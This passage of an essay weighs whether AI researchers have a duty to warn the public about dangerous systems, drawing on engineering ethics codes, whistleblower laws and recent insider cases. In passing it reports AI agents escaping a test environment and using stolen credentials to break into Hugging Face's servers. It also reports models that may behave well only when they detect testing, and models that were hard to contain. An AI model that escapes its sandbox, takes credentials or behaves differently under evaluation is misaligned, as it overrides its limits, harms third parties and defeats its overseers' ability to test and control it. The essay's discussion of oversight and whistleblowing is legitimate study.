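*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine and finds no equivalent of the institutions that hold doctors to their principles. The ACM and the IEEE can expel members, but expelled members can keep working because there is no licensing system. Donald Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force on the software engineers' code, told Xconomy (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018) that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under its 1992 code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". The ACM now prefers to talk with people who break the code.

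An American attempt to license software engineers also failed. The council that writes the country's engineering licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013, but dropped it after April 2019 because only 81 people had taken it over five sittings. There was little reason to take it, since employers did not demand the licence and the law seldom required it.

AI researchers may have a duty to warn the public even though they have no licensing board. Most American engineers have no licence either, and few people would say that an unlicensed engineer may keep quiet about a dangerous boiler. If the duty comes from contributing to the danger, it exists whether or not a board enforces it. Without such institutions, though, AI researchers face no penalty for silence and have no body like NSPE's ethics board to settle doubtful cases.

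Mittelstadt also objects, more fundamentally, that doctors must put their patients' interests first, whereas developers in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. But medicine is the wrong comparison for a duty to warn, because an engineer's client is usually a company too, and the paramount clause protects strangers. AI developers are in much the same position, except that they have not promised to put those strangers first.

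### No agreed standard of safe practice

An engineer who says that a beam is too thin can point to a building code. AI researchers have few such standards, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether the same test result is dangerous. Mittelstadt adds that often no single person fully understands a system or can predict its behaviour, and that problems rarely trace back to one person's decision.

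Sharma replies that professions begin with crude minimum standards and refine them. AI developers already know how to check data for bias and how to red-team their own systems, which means attacking them to find failures. This is a good answer for a badly tested medical tool, but it helps less with a model that may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, since there is no accepted way yet to show that such a model is safe.

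The absence of a standard can itself be a reason to warn. In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, its planned shield against nuclear missiles. Without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, he argued in a series of short essays that no one could ever have good grounds to trust the software, because its designers could not know in advance what an attack would look like, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would have no time to correct errors during a war. Other experts on the panel thought that a better design would make the software feasible.

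Parnas had advantages that most AI employees lack. He was a professor who advised the programme part-time, so resigning did not end his career. His argument rested on the general nature of software, so he could publish it without revealing secrets. But his case shows that an expert can give a precise warning in a field without settled standards, by explaining why nobody can justify a claim of safety. Other experts can then check the reasoning, which they could not do with a bare statement of alarm.

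### When the company's leaders already warn

Morton Thiokol's managers told NASA that the shuttle was ready to fly, but leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the technology they build. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so an employee who repeats this warning tells the public nothing new.

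The objection applies only to general warnings. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, though some thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

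The 2023 statement included none of this information. It gave readers no reason to worry about one model more than another, or to ask what a company was running internally that month. The Axios report is more specific, but it consists largely of employees' opinions. A regulator would need to know which tests the models had failed and what the companies had done about it. The duty to warn would apply to that kind of information, and a chief executive's candour about AI in general is no substitute for disclosing it.

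### Warnings that do harm

A warning about an AI system can itself be dangerous in a way that a report about a weak O-ring was not. To prove that a model can break into computer networks, an employee might have to describe the flaws it exploited, and criminals could use the description. Details of how a company guards its models would help anyone who wanted to steal them.

The risk of revealing a dangerous method is mainly a reason to choose the recipient carefully. The software engineers' code refers to "appropriate persons or authorities", and the ACM's code allows confidential evidence of a violation to go only to appropriate authorities. An employee can give an agency the full test results and leave the method out of anything public. This works only if an agency exists that can understand the material and keep it secure. Without one, the employee may have to choose between an incomplete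 public warning and silence.

False alarms are a separate problem. The ACM's code cautions that careless reporting of risks can itself do harm. An employee who predicts a disaster that never comes will find it harder to be taken seriously the next time, and so will colleagues with better evidence. Fear of raising a false alarm can also make people wait for perfect proof until the warning is useless. A clear duty might reduce both problems. If everyone had to report the same kinds of test result, a single report would look less like a personal campaign, and its author would have less need to exaggerate.

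### Whether codes change what people do

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM's code in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked for their decisions. The researchers told only one group to consider the code, and found no difference between its decisions and the control group's.

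The experiment measured answers to imagined problems after a single reminder, and nobody risked a job or a licence. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a code that people study for years and a tribunal enforces. But it is strong evidence against the idea that publishing another code for AI researchers would be enough. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

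Fifteen years of Quebec's disciplinary decisions include only one violation of the duty to warn, which suggests that enforcement is limited when the offence is silence. An AI company could make silence easier to detect by requiring researchers to record their safety objections and managers to record their answers. Accident investigators could then see who had known of the danger and whom they had told.

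## Warning from inside AI companies since 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. The promise had no time limit and ruled out even criticism based on public facts, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them.

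OpenAI's agreement went much further than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects a company's secrets. Former employees who signed it could not safely repeat even what any member of the public was free to say. It also silenced the people who could otherwise speak most freely, because they no longer had a job to lose.

### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo then helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. He signed it with twelve other current and former employees of frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable general-purpose models). Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

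Like the case for a duty to warn, their reasoning starts from what insiders know and from the companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight. Governments could demand little information about the risks, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements left employees free to complain only to the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they focus on illegal activity and nobody had yet regulated many of the risks. The signatories asked the companies to commit to four principles:

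1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees take concerns to those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
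4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four are promises by the company, and the signatories wanted a right to speak rather than a duty to do so. An employee who saw a dangerous test result and said nothing would break none of the four.

The letter is also more cautious than its title suggests. The signatories accept that employees should start with the board, regulators or an independent organisation once an adequate anonymous process exists. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go to the public. De George's conditions make no exception for inadequate channels. But the signatories do not say who decides whether a process is adequate, and employees and company lawyers would probably disagree about that.

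OpenAI's spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was sympathetic to the signatories but criticized them for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

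Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out test results, but it is hard to see how any agreement prevented them from saying what kinds of danger would justify a disclosure. Their phrase "risk-related concerns" could mean almost anything.

### Raising a concern inside the company

Most whistleblowers go to their employer first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, pays rewards for reports of violations, and three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. This figure appears in *AI Companies*, a page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

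OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. A year later, xAI and Anthropic kept theirs private, according to their answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic published its policy soon afterwards, and OpenAI then updated its own, as The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reported.

How well a whistleblowing policy works depends on who handles the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's original policy gave few specific guarantees. Reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at short notice because they have no fixed term of employment, and those dismissed may lose large future payouts.

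California has since written part of this step into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Before the law existed, people who took concerns to the board could lose their positions. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his concerns about the testing to a board member and lost his place in the programme. He described this in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He also said that OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for taking security concerns directly to the board, whereas Platformer wrote that the company reportedly fired him for leaking.

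### What insiders know about their options

On the same podcast, Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave early results from an anonymous survey of people at frontier AI companies. About 55% of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a risk was serious, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

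AIWI's page presents the findings in words and quotations and doesn't give the number of respondents, so the percentages may be based on very few people. AIWI also distributed the survey partly through its own network, which probably favoured people already interested in whistleblowing. Their ignorance of support organisations is therefore more striking, because their colleagues are unlikely to know more. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage employees from taking it. AIWI has since designed a larger questionnaire with Coventry University, which includes questions that only real insiders should be able to answer.

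The doubts about judging risk matter for any duty to warn that, like NSPE's, relies on professional judgment. AIWI runs a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information or where they work.

### Going to a regulator

SB 53 also forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report to California's attorney general or to federal authorities. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and happens to see an alarming result may not qualify.

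The report must also concern either a breach of the act or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The suspect boiler valves at Boilco would probably not have met that threshold, and neither would the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, if its direct effects were as minor as the prime minister said.

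An earlier California bill, SB 1047, defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law still covers safety staff, who are the most likely to hold the relevant test results. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower statute if they report a violation of the law. But restricting protection by job doesn't fit a duty to warn well, since that duty reached beyond the engineer's own assignment in NSPE's apartment building case.

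The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they discover through their work. Under the AI Act's timetable, this protection extends to breaches of that act from August 2026. An employee still has to point to a breach, but the act requires developers of the most capable models to manage systemic risks, so many dangers could qualify.

Koch said on the podcast that at least one frontier company had no working monitoring for three or four weeks after a major release. He thought such a lapse might break EU law, but that an American employee would find it harder to identify a statute that covered a report of it. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, as it was the night before the Challenger launch.

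Federal law in the United States has a larger gap. It protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers who report hazardous conditions. As of August 2026, it had no equivalent protection for AI employees. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose testers find that a new model can plan cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. Writing before SB 53 became law, they thought it was unclear whether this was illegal, so they doubted that an employee fired for telling a government agency could challenge the dismissal.

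The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect that employee. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths, and employees could not sign away the protection. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to adopt them. If Congress does not adopt them before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

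The bill would cover reports to managers and government officials but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears too. They defend these limits by arguing that a broader law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. According to The Information, AI companies have used a similar argument about trade secrets in lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections. Concern about trade secrets is a good reason to restrict who receives a technical report, but it does little to justify leaving employees unprotected when they report to the government.

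### Going public

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an American employee who gives confidential documents to a newspaper. Koch warned that an employee who goes public first can also lose an SEC reward, because the agency may no longer regard the information as new. Many insiders have responded by staying anonymous. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

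Anonymity protects the source but weakens the warning, because readers cannot judge what the person was in a position to know and regulators cannot ask follow-up questions. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" proposes a verifiably anonymous channel to regulators, which would let them ask those questions without exposing the employee.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

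In July 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of METR's points of contact. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

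OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say what the information was.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

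Further details appear in Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a critical commentary by people who support AI whistleblowers. Wang said that an IT error had left an executive's email accessible to her, and that she had opened it accidentally and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI had published no evidence for its version by 12 October, when the commentary appeared.

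Both sides may be partly right, because a researcher can break a company's information rules by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Without the messages, outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, or whether the company would have ignored the same breach by someone less troublesome. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with a similar problem of proof. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

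The three researchers say they were doing their jobs, not blowing the whistle. Even if they had gone to METR with a warning, the law would have given them little help. METR is neither a manager nor a public authority, so a report to it falls outside both SB 53 and the federal bill. American lawmakers have not provided for reports to an "independent organization with relevant expertise", the kind of recipient that the signatories of the Right to Warn letter saw a need for. METR fits that description, and it can understand a technical report better than most government offices.

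### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation in a series of posts on X, which Nolan (2026) covered in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

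Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of the warning while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), but he also published a plan to keep building AI.

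The posts reached about 100 million people within days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Three US senators with very different views on AI then backed the same safety bill, as The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported. The speaker of the New York City Council, which was considering its own bills, invited Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in shortly before his resignation also contributed to this attention. But Coxon clearly met De George's weaker test of a reasonable chance of success.

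Coxon's main charge was a judgment about a race between companies, not a finding about a particular system, so he had a right to make it but no duty to. He was also freer to speak than someone who signed OpenAI's exit agreement in early 2024.

Coxon gave up his job, but he could then address millions of people, and his former chief executive largely agreed with him. By contrast, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni after they communicated with a few specialists who could check technical details. If other employees conclude that it is safer to give a general warning when they leave than a specific one while still employed, the public will hear many warnings, but regulators will learn little about particular models.

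### Does a duty demand self-sacrifice?

Giving a warning can damage a person's career, as it did for Boisjoly and the BART engineers. An AI employee may also lose shares worth many years' salary. Critics can fairly say that a duty to warn demands heroism if those who warn are not protected, and that most people will ignore the duty or avoid learning anything they would have to report.

Whistleblowers do suffer for speaking out, but how much varies a good deal. AIWI followed six named whistleblowers. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company where the concern arose. Another was legally vindicated but cannot find work. These six were prominent enough to study, so their experiences are a poor guide to what would happen to an unknown employee, who would have fewer offers of help.

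Defenders of a duty can reply that it would protect the person who speaks. If employees have only a right to warn, warning is a choice, and managers can call that choice disloyal. A shared duty makes reporting an ordinary part of the work. An employee can tell a manager that the report is required, which is easier than defending it as a personal decision. A court might also take the duty into account, as the IEEE hoped in the BART case.

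A duty to warn would help AI researchers most inside the company, where much of the pressure to stay quiet is social. It would help less against an employer determined to get rid of someone. American states require doctors and teachers to report suspected child abuse, and give those who report in good faith immunity from lawsuits. Without similar protection, a duty to warn could leave an AI researcher worse off, since their employer could punish them for speaking and a professional body for staying silent.

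The objection is therefore strongest against a duty to go to the press, where American law offers the least protection. It is much weaker against a duty to tell a manager and then the attorney general, at least for safety staff covered by SB 53, because their employer cannot legally punish them for doing so. The company might still find another reason to dismiss them.
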